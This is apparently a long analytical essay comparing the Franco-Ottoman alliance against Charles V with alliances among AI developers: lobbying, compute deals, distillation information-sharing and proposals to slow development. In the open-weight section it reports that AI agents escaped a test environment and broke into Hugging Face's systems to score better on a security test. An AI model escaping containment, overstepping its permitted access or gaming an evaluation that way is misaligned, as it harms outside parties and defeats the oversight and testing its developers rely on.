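The economist Murat Iyigun tried to measure how far the Ottomans protected the Protestants. *Luther and Suleyman* (Iyigun 2008) used the political scientist Peter Brecke's catalogue of violent conflicts from 1401 to 1700. According to the *Chapter 6 Appendix* to Iyigun's later book, Iyigun counted the conflicts that began among or within the states of continental Europe in each year from 1451 to 1700, and tested whether there were fewer when the Ottomans were fighting in Europe. The test was a Poisson regression, a statistical method for events that happen only a few times a year or not at all. It accounted for population, conflicts in the previous year and Ottoman wars elsewhere.

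Iyigun found that around 1500, Ottoman conquests reduced new conflicts among Europeans by roughly 25 per cent and longer-running ones by more than 15 per cent. The proposed explanation is that rulers who were busy defending themselves against the Ottomans had fewer resources for fighting each other or suppressing heretics.

The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier version of the study, *Ottoman Conquests and European Ecclesiastical Pluralism* (2006), put the reduction at about 45 per cent for 1451 to 1600. The later figure of 25 per cent is for 1500, seventeen years before Luther began his protest. In the appendix's equations, the effect weakens steadily and disappears between 1578 and 1593. The same equations give a reduction of only about 10 to 14 per cent for 1540.

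The evidence on religious wars is even thinner. Iyigun ran three regressions on wars between Protestants and Catholics from 1521 to 1650, and the Ottoman effect was statistically significant in only one. The appendix lists just a few of these wars, and only the Schmalkaldic War of 1546 to 1547 took place during Charles's reign.

That war fits the theory well, since Charles sought his truce with Suleiman partly so that he could fight it. His reason for seeking the truce shows the connection better than the regressions do. The Ottomans probably helped German Protestantism survive, but the bargains at Nuremberg and afterwards are stronger evidence for this than a precise percentage.

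The study also describes an average effect, and France was an exception. Ottoman attacks gave most Christian rulers a reason to stop fighting each other, but made it easier for Francis to fight Charles. Iyigun acknowledges that Francis was readier than the Habsburgs and the papacy to cooperate with the Ottomans.

### Would Suleiman have fought without France?

Most of this pressure on Charles came from Ottoman wars, but how much the French alliance contributed to those wars is a separate question. Suleiman had his own reasons for besieging Vienna, although Charles's supporters blamed Francis because Rincón had visited Suleiman the year before. Under Ottoman law, Suleiman's victory at Mohács had made him king of Hungary. In 1528 he gave the kingdom to Zapolya, whom Ferdinand's troops had defeated the previous year, and promised to help him. After that, he could hardly ignore Ferdinand, whatever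 Rincón said.

The table gives a rough judgement on each of the main campaigns:

| Campaign | Suleiman's own reasons | What France contributed | Likely without France? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna, 1529 | To support Zapolya against Ferdinand | Encouragement, money for Zapolya | Yes |
| Western Hungary, 1532 | War with Ferdinand, rivalry with Charles | Francis asked him to turn back | Yes |
| Tunis, 1534 | A base near Sicily | Perhaps some influence on the raids in Italy | Probably |
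| Apulia, 1537 | Rivalry with Charles | The choice of Italy and the timing | Probably not |
| Buda, 1541 | Zapolya's death, Ferdinand's attack | Nothing clear | Yes |
| Esztergom, 1543 | To answer the Habsburg attack on Pest | An agreement on timing | Probably |
| Nice and Toulon, 1543 to 1544 | Prestige and plunder | The request, the target and the harbour | No |

French diplomacy influenced Ottoman fleets much more than Ottoman armies. Suleiman usually marched into Hungary in response to events there, and his campaign of 1541 did not depend on French diplomacy. Zapolya had died in July 1540, just after the birth of his son, John Sigismund. Ferdinand saw an opportunity and sent troops to besiege Buda in 1541, but Zapolya's widow, Isabella, held out until the Ottomans arrived and drove off the besiegers. Suleiman then kept the city and sent Isabella and her son to Transylvania.

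Suleiman might have been more cautious if Charles had been on good terms with France and free to send his whole army east. But Francis had gone to war with Charles in 1521, before allying with Suleiman, and would probably have kept fighting for Milan without the alliance. Francis and Suleiman would have benefited from each other's wars even if they had never communicated. The alliance added the expedition of 1537, Barbarossa's voyage to France, warnings and some supplies.

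### Did the alliance save France?

Charles invaded France on a large scale in 1536 and 1544. If the Ottomans saved France from conquest, their influence should be visible in at least one of these campaigns.

The Ottoman front had little visible effect on Charles in 1536. He had spent at least a million ducats on the Tunis expedition the year before, but he still had enough men and money to invade Provence. Suleiman's main army stayed at home, and Barbarossa's brief raid on Calabria came when the invasion was already failing. The expedition may have left Charles with less money, but it had also brought him to Italy as a victorious commander.

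In 1544 Charles came much closer to Paris. He spent about six weeks taking the fortress of Saint-Dizier, then marched through Champagne and down the Marne to Château-Thierry, some fifty miles from the capital. The Ottoman fleet had left French waters in May. Ottoman troops were still taking fortresses in Hungary, but Charles did not turn back to defend them. The alliance had even strengthened his army, because anger over Barbarossa's stay in Toulon had helped him obtain German troops.

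The delay at Saint-Dizier, lack of money and Henry VIII's choice of targets did more to protect Paris than Suleiman did. Charles and Henry had planned to march inland without stopping at fortified places. In a July 1544 letter printed by British History Online, Charles's ambassador says he reminded Henry of this, and Henry replied coldly that most of his army was already besieging Montreuil and that part of it would besiege Boulogne. The ambassador thought these sieges would have been excellent two months earlier.

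The Ottomans may have had some influence on the preparations. According to another letter in British History Online, Charles explained in December 1543 that he had been slow to answer a proposal from Henry partly because he had to attend the Diet and provide for the security of Spain, Naples and Milan. With Barbarossa in Toulon, he had good reason to worry about all three. But he was making excuses to an impatient ally, and he still invaded France the following summer.

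The truce of 1538 is better evidence that the Ottoman front helped Francis by diverting Charles. The collection *François Ier et l'espace politique italien* attributes the truce to Francis and Charles both lacking the resources to keep fighting. Charles had paid for the Tunis expedition three years earlier and was committed to another war against the Ottomans. He let Francis keep most of his conquests, and might have demanded more if he had faced only one enemy.

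Something similar may have happened in 1529, when Charles let Francis keep Burgundy while Suleiman was marching on Vienna. Charles did not give up Milan either time. The Ottoman war probably helped Francis get better terms, but there is little sign that it saved France from conquest.

### Who paid for the sultan's gains

Suleiman's own gains were larger and lasted longer. He made Buda, only about 125 miles from Vienna, the capital of an Ottoman province, with 2,000 Janissaries (his elite infantry), 6,000 cavalry and a fleet of gunboats. The loss of Buda shocked the Diet into voting, for the first time, to send an army into Hungary, which lay outside the Empire. In 1542 this army of 50,000 men besieged Pest, across the river from Buda, but gave up for lack of supplies. The next year Suleiman took Esztergom and Székesfehérvár, the city where Hungary crowned its kings.

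Smaller places fell faster. In 1556 delegates from Lower Austria gave the Diet a list of 262 towns, castles and manors that the Ottomans had captured in the previous thirty years. Only thirteen are known to have resisted for more than ten days. Tracy attributes this mainly to the Ottomans' superior siegecraft. Ottoman soldiers routinely dug their own trenches, whereas European mercenaries thought digging was beneath them and left it to hired or conscripted peasants.

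France seems to have helped with the Ottoman conquests of 1543 by keeping Charles busy. Hungarian envoys believed he had promised to bring them an army, but he was fighting Francis instead. But Tracy thinks Charles had good reasons to avoid a large commitment in the east and had learned to answer such requests vaguely. The French war may have been a convenient excuse. The best evidence is that after making peace with France in 1544, when he was free to go to Hungary, he sent an ambassador to negotiate with the sultan.

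The people of Hungary suffered most from these campaigns. Suleiman's conquests divided the kingdom into three parts, with the Ottomans in the centre, the Habsburgs in the north and west, and Zapolya's family in Transylvania. Garrisons on both sides of the new frontier raided for booty even when their rulers were officially at peace. Ferdinand's subjects in Austria and Bohemia paid higher taxes for the defence, as did the Germans.

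Francis could say that he had often asked Suleiman to leave Hungary alone. He had asked Suleiman to attack southern Italy instead, and the people of Apulia and Calabria suffered as a result.

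## AI developers that have joined forces with rivals they oppose

AI companies have also joined forces with rivals they distrusted or had publicly condemned. Most of these arrangements were business deals or lobbying. Only one was clearly an alliance of weaker companies against the strongest.

The leading AI developer depends on the measure. Anthropic led on the capability of public models in November 2026, when the independent tester Artificial Analysis scored its Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 on an index of benchmarks and ranked an OpenAI model second. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which had absorbed his AI company xAI in February, led on computing power at a single site. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September that SpaceX's Colossus 2 was the largest AI data centre in operation, but a company with many smaller sites could have more computing power in total. OpenAI, the maker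 of ChatGPT, led by most measures in early 2025.

The table gives a judgement on each case. "Cartel-like" means that competitors agree to hold back what they sell or to keep others out.

| Case | Partners | Target | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's restructuring, 2024 to 2025 | Meta and Musk | OpenAI | Balancing |
| Gulf investment, 2025 to 2026 | Anthropic and state-backed funds | Nobody | Commerce |
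| Colossus, 2026 | Anthropic and SpaceX | Nobody | Commerce |
| Open Secure AI Alliance, 2026 | Nvidia and more than 100 others | Restrictions on open models | Lobbying, with some balancing |
| Warnings about open-weight models, 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Developers of downloadable models | Lobbying |
| Information on distillation, 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Chinese developers | Joint defence, with some cartel risk |
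| Limits on pace, 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic, in principle | Nobody | Cartel-like in form, for safety |

### Meta, Musk and OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and by 2024 it wanted to become a more conventional company that could raise money more easily. Musk, one of its founders, sued that year, alleging that OpenAI had betrayed its mission. By then he was running xAI, a competitor.

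Meta, another competitor, took the same side in December. It wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asking him to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company (Reuters, *Meta urges California attorney general to stop OpenAI from becoming for-profit*, 2024). Meta argued that startups would learn to take advantage of nonprofit status until they were about to make money. The argument was reasonable, but Meta also stood to gain if OpenAI had trouble raising funds.

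In 2023, Musk offered to fight Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in a cage match. But Rogelberg (2026) recounts in *2 years after Musk challenged Zuckerberg to a cage match* that on 3 February 2025 Zuckerberg texted Musk to offer help with Musk's work for the US government. Musk then asked whether Zuckerberg was open to "bidding on the OpenAI IP with me and some others", and Zuckerberg suggested that they talk about it live.

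Musk made an unsolicited $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI that month without him. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's board rejected it unanimously and that the company called it a "sham bid" meant to hamper its fundraising. Musk's lawyer later told Bonta that Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed as it was, according to Fidelity's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. This is consistent with both OpenAI's suspicion that the bid was mainly an obstacle and Musk's stated objection to the restructuring.

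The effort failed. Bonta's office declined to join the lawsuit, and OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, with Microsoft holding 27 per cent. Neither Meta nor Zuckerberg had signed Musk's letter of intent. When OpenAI asked a judge to make Meta hand over its documents about any bid, Meta objected, saying OpenAI should get them from Musk, CTV News reported.

This is the clearest case of balancing, because two weaker developers were trying to hold back the leader. But there is no evidence that they planned the letter together, and they did no more than consult each other about the bid. Meta was also competing by spending heavily on its own models and offering OpenAI's researchers pay packages of $100 million or more.

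### Anthropic and the Gulf funds

Anthropic's partners in the Gulf were investors rather than rivals, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had misgivings about them. The company had turned down Saudi money in 2024 on national security grounds. In July 2025 Wired published a memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would now seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators and said he was not thrilled about it. But he thought it would be much harder to stay at the frontier without Gulf capital, and that it would be hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should benefit from its success. He wanted the investors to have a financial stake but no other influence.

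In September 2025, Anthropic named Qatar's sovereign wealth fund as a "significant" investor in a $13 billion funding round, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025). MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, joined a round in February 2026, and GIC, Singapore's sovereign fund, lists MGX among the investors in a later one.

The money helped Anthropic compete with OpenAI, but the investors had not taken Anthropic's side. The National (2026) noted that MGX had also made a major investment in OpenAI the year before. A fund that backs both competitors is spreading its risk, so this was ordinary finance, even if Amodei's reasons for accepting the money sounded like those of a ruler taking help from a partner he despised.

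### Anthropic's deal with SpaceX

Early in 2026 Musk called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil", but in May his company SpaceX rented Anthropic a whole data centre. Ji reports in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* that Musk said he had spent time with Anthropic's staff and "no one set off my evil detector". Musk added that SpaceX had already moved its own training to Colossus 2.

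Anthropic got the use of Colossus 1 in Memphis, which has more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. It badly needed them because it had been rationing access to its models. Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it was doubling the five-hour usage limits on its coding tool for most paying customers.

The terms grew quickly. Willison (2026) quotes the original price from the prospectus SpaceX filed for its stock market listing. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared that document with the one Anthropic filed in October for its own listing:

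| Term | SpaceX's filing, June 2026 | Anthropic's filing, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Most that Anthropic could pay in total | About $44 billion to $46 billion | $120.5 billion |
| Earliest date to give notice | After three months | January and March 2027, for two agreements |
| Notice required from either side | 90 days | 90 days |

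The partners came to depend on each other. In its third-quarter filing, SpaceX reported that an unnamed "Customer B" had supplied 34.5 per cent of its revenue, or about $5 billion. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the customer was Anthropic, which made it a bigger client than the US government. SpaceX's AI unit turned its first profit that quarter. In November Musk said that Anthropic wanted another 10 gigawatts (Seyfferth, 2026, *Musk*), more than thirty times the capacity of the original deal.

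SpaceX probably rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic for commercial reasons rather than to strengthen OpenAI's closest competitor, even though Musk was suing OpenAI at the time. SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centres, partly because the chips did not match (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). It told US regulators that the Anthropic agreements were ordinary business and that it could easily find other customers or use the capacity itself. It had a legal reason to play down its dependence on the agreements, because it would have had to make public any contract it depended on heavily. Still, SpaceX rents computing power to almost anyone who can pay. Its customers include Google, at about $920 million a month, and a smaller developer, Reflection AI, at $150 million (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*).

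The deal may have widened the gap between the two partners' models. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, saw it as evidence against the idea that SpaceX's Grok would stay at the frontier, because a developer trying to keep up does not give away computing power.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell access to closed models, which stay on computers they control.

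In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, to score better on a security test. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, commercial closed models refused to help because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so its staff used GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model.

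Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, launched the Open Secure AI Alliance within days. In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, it used the incident to argue that defenders need models they can inspect and run themselves. It asked governments to treat open models as defensive assets and warned that blanket restrictions would concentrate power in "a few closed providers". The members offered each other security tools. SpaceX released the code of its coding agent and said it planned to release the Grok models too.

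StorageReview's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing. Several members have close ties to these companies, however, so the membership does not really suggest a coalition against the leaders. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest outside shareholder, and Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic. SpaceX joined while Anthropic was becoming its largest customer. Nvidia has a partnership with Anthropic. It also helped OpenAI, Anthropic and Google found an earlier security group, which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024) describes.

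Financial interests better explain which side each company took. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* points out that a chip maker gains from every additional model, whoever makes it, while cheap open models threaten the margins of companies that sell access to closed ones. For Nvidia, then, the alliance was mainly a way to lobby for a larger market. It was closer to balancing against stronger rivals for smaller developers such as Mistral and Reflection AI, which could use shared tools and favourable rules to compete with the leaders.

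### The leaders on open-weight models

OpenAI and Anthropic were not friendly either. During the 2026 Super Bowl, Anthropic mocked OpenAI's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei apologised in March for a leaked memo in which he had called OpenAI's staff "gullible" and its supporters "Twitter morons".

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* describes how, by that summer, both companies were warning Washington about powerful open-weight models. Amodei argued, correctly, that once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. But tighter rules would also hurt competitors who give their models away, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the rules could amount to regulatory capture, in which large companies shape safety rules to keep smaller ones out.

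OpenAI and Anthropic have similar interests and lobbied in parallel, but "unite" is too strong a word for what they did. There is no sign that they agreed to exclude anyone. OpenAI has released an open-weight model, and in July it signed an industry letter supporting such models, which Anthropic did not sign. The two companies also backed different versions of a Massachusetts safety bill. Anthropic's preferred version required independent testing every six months and let the state sue companies that broke the rules, and OpenAI's did not.

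### Sharing information about distillation

The leading developers worked together more closely against distillation, in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another's. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using more than 24,000 fake accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude.

In April OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to share information about attempts to copy their models through unauthorised distillation, according to Tech Brew's *AI's biggest rivals unite against China*. They planned to do it through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit they had founded with Microsoft in 2023. Each company sees only the accounts on its own service, so a warning from one could help the others spot the same customer. The companies argued that copied models might lack safeguards, such as those against helping someone make a deadly pathogen. They also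 had money at stake, since US officials estimated that unauthorised distillation cost billions of dollars a year in lost profit.

The three companies worried that antitrust authorities might see the exchange as collusion and wanted assurances first. Sharing evidence of fake accounts seems fairly harmless, like banks warning each other about fraud. The companies would be acting like a cartel if they used the channel to agree on prices or on which competitors could buy access.

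The developers have had more visible success in persuading the US government than in stopping the copying. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said his office regarded Chinese distillation as a form of intellectual property theft. Supporters of open models fear that treating distillation as theft could lead to restrictions on models made without copying.

### Proposals to limit the pace

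The most ambitious proposals would have competitors slow down together. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a mechanism to coordinate a worldwide pause. After the break-in at Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international system that could slow development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the wording. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explains that the signatories wanted governments involved because a developer that slowed down alone could lose its position, even though everyone might be safer if all developers did so.

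By September, Altman and Amodei had publicly agreed that AI development needed to slow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment but noted that other forces were still pushing to speed development up.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then proposed industry-wide limits based on perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values indicating better prediction. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words. The result depends on the text and on how the model divides it into pieces, so companies would have to agree on a common test.

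On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked developers to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, so a developer can slow down a little without waiting for the others.

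An agreement between competitors to hold back their products has the form of a cartel and would normally hurt customers. But this agreement would be an odd way to protect a lead, because its cap on capability would stop the leaders first and give everyone else time to catch up. The required safeguards could help the leaders stay ahead if only the richest companies could afford them.

The proposals had not produced a binding agreement by early December. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he argued that perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to game.

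## Whether the alliance is a model for combining against a leading AI developer

Francis and Suleiman disapproved of each other's religion, cooperated badly, and both kept their thrones against a ruler neither could contain alone. It is tempting to conclude that AI developers who fear a leader should also overcome their dislike of each other and combine. That argument has six premises:

1. The followers fear the leader more than they dislike each other.
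2. Together they have the resources to match the leader or slow it down.
3. Loose cooperation is enough.
4. They have time to combine.
5. The leader cannot buy one of them off.
6. The partner is not a worse danger than the leader.

The record from 1525 to 1547 supports the premise about fear and, at least for France, the premise about the partner. It contradicts the premise about buying off and gives mixed support to the other three. AI developers would probably be in a worse position than Francis and Suleiman on nearly all six premises.

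### How often states have combined in time

Balancing often failed in other systems of states, although European history makes it look normal. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth 2007) collected eight studies of such systems, including ancient Assyria, the rise of Rome and China's Warring States, to test whether weaker states usually combined in time to prevent hegemony, in which one state controls the foreign policy of the rest. In these cases the outcome was hegemony "over and over again". The same work also appeared as an article, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues 2007). *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (Nexon 2009), a review of four books on the subject, also rejected the idea that balance is the normal condition of international politics.

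These studies cover whole systems of states over centuries, so they can't be used to estimate the odds for two companies, but their explanations are more useful. Each threatened state hopes that another will resist the rising power, which can offer some of them a share of the gains. States are also unsure which rival is the real threat, and they may agree too late.

Europe is only a partial exception. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson 2010) compared coalitions over five centuries and found that European states often combined against a would-be hegemon on the continent but much less often against the leading sea power. The more concentrated naval power was, the fewer and smaller the opposing coalitions were. States joined the leading sea power more often than they opposed it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers cared more about access to markets than about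 taking land from other great powers.

Charles threatened France as a land power. He claimed Burgundy and invaded twice. So far, a leading AI developer is more like a sea power, because other companies can buy from it, supply it or invest in it. They may prefer a share of its business to an alliance against it. That could change if its systems became able to put most of them out of business.

### Fear of the leader and dislike of the partner

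*Strange Bedfellows* (Resnick, 2010) defines an alliance of convenience as security cooperation that ideological and geopolitical adversaries begin because a third party threatens them both. France and the Ottomans fit only half of this definition, because they were religious opponents but had no common border and mostly wanted different places. *Christian Allies of the Ottoman Empire* (Gürkan, 2010) notes that distant Christian states found it especially easy to deal with the sultan because they had less to fear from him.

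France and the Ottoman Empire were far apart, but two AI developers compete for the same customers, researchers and chips, so each gains directly when the other does badly. They may therefore make worse partners than Francis and Suleiman did, even if they dislike each other less than a Catholic king and a Muslim sultan were expected to.

*When Do Ideological Enemies Ally?* (2021), by Mark Haas, another political scientist, argues that the answer depends partly on how susceptible each state is to ideological change at home and on the nature of the differences between them. His *Frenemies* applies this argument to Britain and France's failure to ally with the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany in the 1930s. The argument fits Francis quite well, because he had little reason to fear that his subjects would become Muslims, whereas Protestantism, which he persecuted, was spreading in France.

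A company can be more vulnerable than a kingdom in this respect because its employees can leave. A developer that recruited people by promising caution might lose some of them if it joined forces with a company they considered reckless.

Resnick also found that a despised partner can be hard to bargain with. He compared three theories of how the United States bargains with allies of convenience. Two predicted success, one because America was powerful and the other because its political system constrained the president. The third predicted that the same constraints would make presidents bargain badly, and it best explained American dealings with Iraq during the Iran-Iraq War of 1980 to 1988. In *Allies of Convenience*, Resnick (2019) adds that leaders struggle to win support at home for controversial partners and negotiate less effectively with unfriendly autocracies than with friendly liberal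 states.

Francis had a similar handicap, because he could not openly stock a harbour for a fleet he denied inviting. A chief executive who had to conceal a partnership from staff or investors might also struggle to plan properly, though companies answer to different people than presidents do.

The premise about fear also requires the followers to agree on who the leader is. In March 2026 a White House economic official, Ryan Baasch, said that at least five American developers were at the frontier and that one overtook another on some benchmark every week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). In such a market, a developer that joined a coalition against the current leader might strengthen a company that soon took the lead itself.

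### An illustration with computing power

In an invented example, the leader, the developer with the most computing power, has 40 units, and two followers have 25 and 20. If the followers pool their 45 units, they lose some to incompatible chips, slow connections and duplicated work. They match the leader only if they keep at least 40 of the 45, or 89 per cent.

Suppose instead that the coalition wastes nothing and starts ahead, 45 to 40. If the leader's continuous growth rate is higher by *g* a year, it catches up after ln(45/40)/*g* years. With a difference of 0.5, this takes 0.236 years, or just under three months. That difference is large but not absurd. If the coalition doubled its computing power in a year, the leader would slightly more than triple its own.

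| Leader's extra growth rate per year | Time to draw level if pooling keeps 100% | Time to draw level if pooling keeps 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 months | 8 months |
| 0.25 | 5.7 months | 3.2 months |
| 0.5 | 2.8 months | 1.6 months |

If both sides grow at the same rate, the coalition stays ahead. The table's results therefore depend heavily on whether the leader grows faster, which the coalition may be unable to change.

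Pooling computing power may become easier. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes training methods that need less communication between computers, which would help two companies train one model in separate data centres. But the methods do not reduce the number of chips needed, and the leading companies can quickly adopt them too.

More computing power also brings diminishing returns. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models AI rivalry between two countries and assumes that quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles its pace. If the same rule applied here and all three developers had equally good models, the larger follower would progress at 79 per cent of the leader's pace on its own, and the coalition at 106 per cent. Both the leader's advantage and the benefit of pooling would then be smaller than the differences in computing power.

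A follower could gain more from copying the leader than from an ally. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. Fewer ideas are left to copy as the gap closes, so the follower needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped completely. If it had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. Gan fitted the model to an assumed scenario, so these figures are illustrations rather than measurements. They suggest that pooled computing power is most useful for the last part of the gap, when there is little left to copy.

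### Slowing the leader instead

Francis wanted the Ottomans to keep Charles busy elsewhere, and to some extent they did, since Charles could not ignore a fleet off Naples. A rival laboratory may not divert any of a leading AI developer's resources, because the developer does not have to guard its data centres against another company's training run and can ignore a coalition's research.

Competition for customers could still have some effect because, as Gan points out, serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer all use the same chips. A leader that was losing customers might move chips from capabilities research to serving customers. But it might instead take them from safety research, which gets only 5 per cent of computing power in Gan's full-speed scenario. The coalition would then have made the leader more careless without slowing it.

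The followers could also try to slow the leader through lawsuits, lobbying or a negotiated limit, as some already have. These methods would require them to share much less than training a model together would.

### Loose cooperation and competition law

Loose cooperation with the Ottomans probably improved the terms Francis got from Charles in 1529 and 1538, but it never won him Milan. Gürkan describes a similar pattern among the Italian states. Most of their proposed alliances with the Ottomans came to nothing because joint military action was so hard to arrange, but they still used the possibility of an alliance as leverage.

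AI developers can exchange warnings or lobby together in this way. Matching a leader is more demanding, because the partners would have to share code, data, researchers and control over chips. Francis and Suleiman never shared control of anything, and in most years they only consulted each other.

*External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation* (Niou and Zeigler 2019) offers a more optimistic theory. It models rivals who face a common enemy but distrust each other. In the model, distrust makes each ally commit more resources and leave less of the work to its partner, which improves their chances of winning. The weaker ally commits a larger share of its resources than the stronger one. Francis did spend heavily on fighting Charles, but little of that money went to joint operations.

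Competition law is a further obstacle for companies. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, identifies four main concerns under American law: agreements to restrict output, fix prices or divide up a market, and exchanges of commercially sensitive information. He thinks even an unfounded fear of prosecution could deter developers from useful safety work, including sharing tests and pooling computing power for safety research.

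The legal risk depends on what the partners do. European Union rules recognise that joint research can benefit customers, especially when each partner contributes skills the other lacks. An agreement to pause is harder to defend because it restricts output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated pause Anthropic had suggested. Two developers trailing the leader could therefore face less legal risk if they built a dangerous model together than if they agreed not to build one.

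American companies have also had little official guidance. At the end of the Biden administration, the antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, says the agencies had called them no longer reliable. In February 2026 the agencies asked for views on a replacement and later extended the deadline to 21 May, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026).

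Francis also faced a ban, under canon law, but Paul III never enforced it against him, and Francis could wait to see whether he would. A company's lawyers would worry more about a regulator who can take the company to court.

### Time to combine

France and the Ottomans needed years to learn how to work together. Their most successful joint campaign, in Corsica, came in 1553, twenty-eight years after the first letters and six years after Francis died. Cooperation was still useful that late because Charles had never pulled too far ahead.

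A lead in AI might grow faster than Charles V's did. In Gan's scenario, AI progresses in eighteen months from models that can automate machine-learning engineering to models that surpass human scientists in every field. The second half of that progress takes about three months, because better models speed up the research. Francis and Suleiman needed about seven months for one exchange of messages and a voyage.

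Companies can communicate instantly, but they would still need time to negotiate a contract, satisfy regulators and make two sets of computers work together. They might do this in three months if they had prepared, but a coalition that formed only after the leader had become frightening would probably be too late.

Agreeing on a pause with the leader would gain time, but perhaps not much. Chips keep accumulating during a pause, so the longer the agreement had lasted, the faster a party could advance by secretly breaking it. In Gan's main example, keeping the agreement is worthwhile for both countries for 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, they could keep it for 31.8 months.

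### The leader's offers

Francis made a separate peace with Charles three times, so the premise that the leader cannot buy off a follower does not hold for the sixteenth century. Kaufman and colleagues found that other rising powers also exploited their rivals' temptation to make private deals.

Charles's best offer was Milan, which was too valuable for him to give up. A leading AI developer can make offers that require less sacrifice. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan 2025), a Georgetown University study, lists four things that large technology companies can withhold from competitors: computing power, data, models and ways of reaching customers. A company that can withhold these things can also supply them to one follower on good terms. In the invented example, if the leader rented the smaller follower's 20 units, it would have 60 units to the larger follower's 25.

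The leader could also hire a follower's best researchers or, if regulators allowed it, buy the company. Charles had no comparable way to acquire France. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX shows how quickly a company can start selling computing power to a developer that the company's owner has publicly condemned.

Companies, unlike kings, can sign a contract that penalizes desertion and have a court enforce it, whereas Suleiman could only lock up an ambassador. But the penalty helps only if it exceeds what the leading developer is willing to pay a member to leave.

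### The partner and the people outside

Whether the Ottomans were a worse danger than Charles depended on where one lived. They were too far away to conquer France, but the Byzantines, who made a similar bargain with them, were their neighbours. Gürkan explains that the Ottomans allied with Byzantine emperors, especially during civil wars, and that Ottoman raiders used these alliances to get to know the terrain of Thrace, which the Ottomans eventually conquered. Balkan rulers who invited the Ottomans into their disputes often became vassals and later lost their lands.

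An alliance between AI developers would resemble the Byzantine case more than the French one, because the partner would learn things it could keep. Barbarossa took his galleys home when he left Toulon, but a partner that has copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, still has them after the alliance ends. This makes desertion more damaging and a reckless partner more dangerous, even if it stays loyal. Under Gan's rule, access to all 45 units would let the smaller follower in the example progress 50% faster than it could alone.

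Outsiders suffered much of the harm from the Franco-Ottoman alliance. On his way home from helping Francis, Barbarossa carried off the people of Lipari, who had no say in whether to fight for Francis's claim to Milan. If two allied developers cut corners on safety to catch a leader and lost control of a powerful system, most of the victims would also be people who had no part in the decision.

Slowing only the leader can also be risky. In Gan's model, some rules that lower the risk from the leader's own work raise the risk for the world. A rival that is still racing catches up when both have very capable models, so either developer might then cause a catastrophe.

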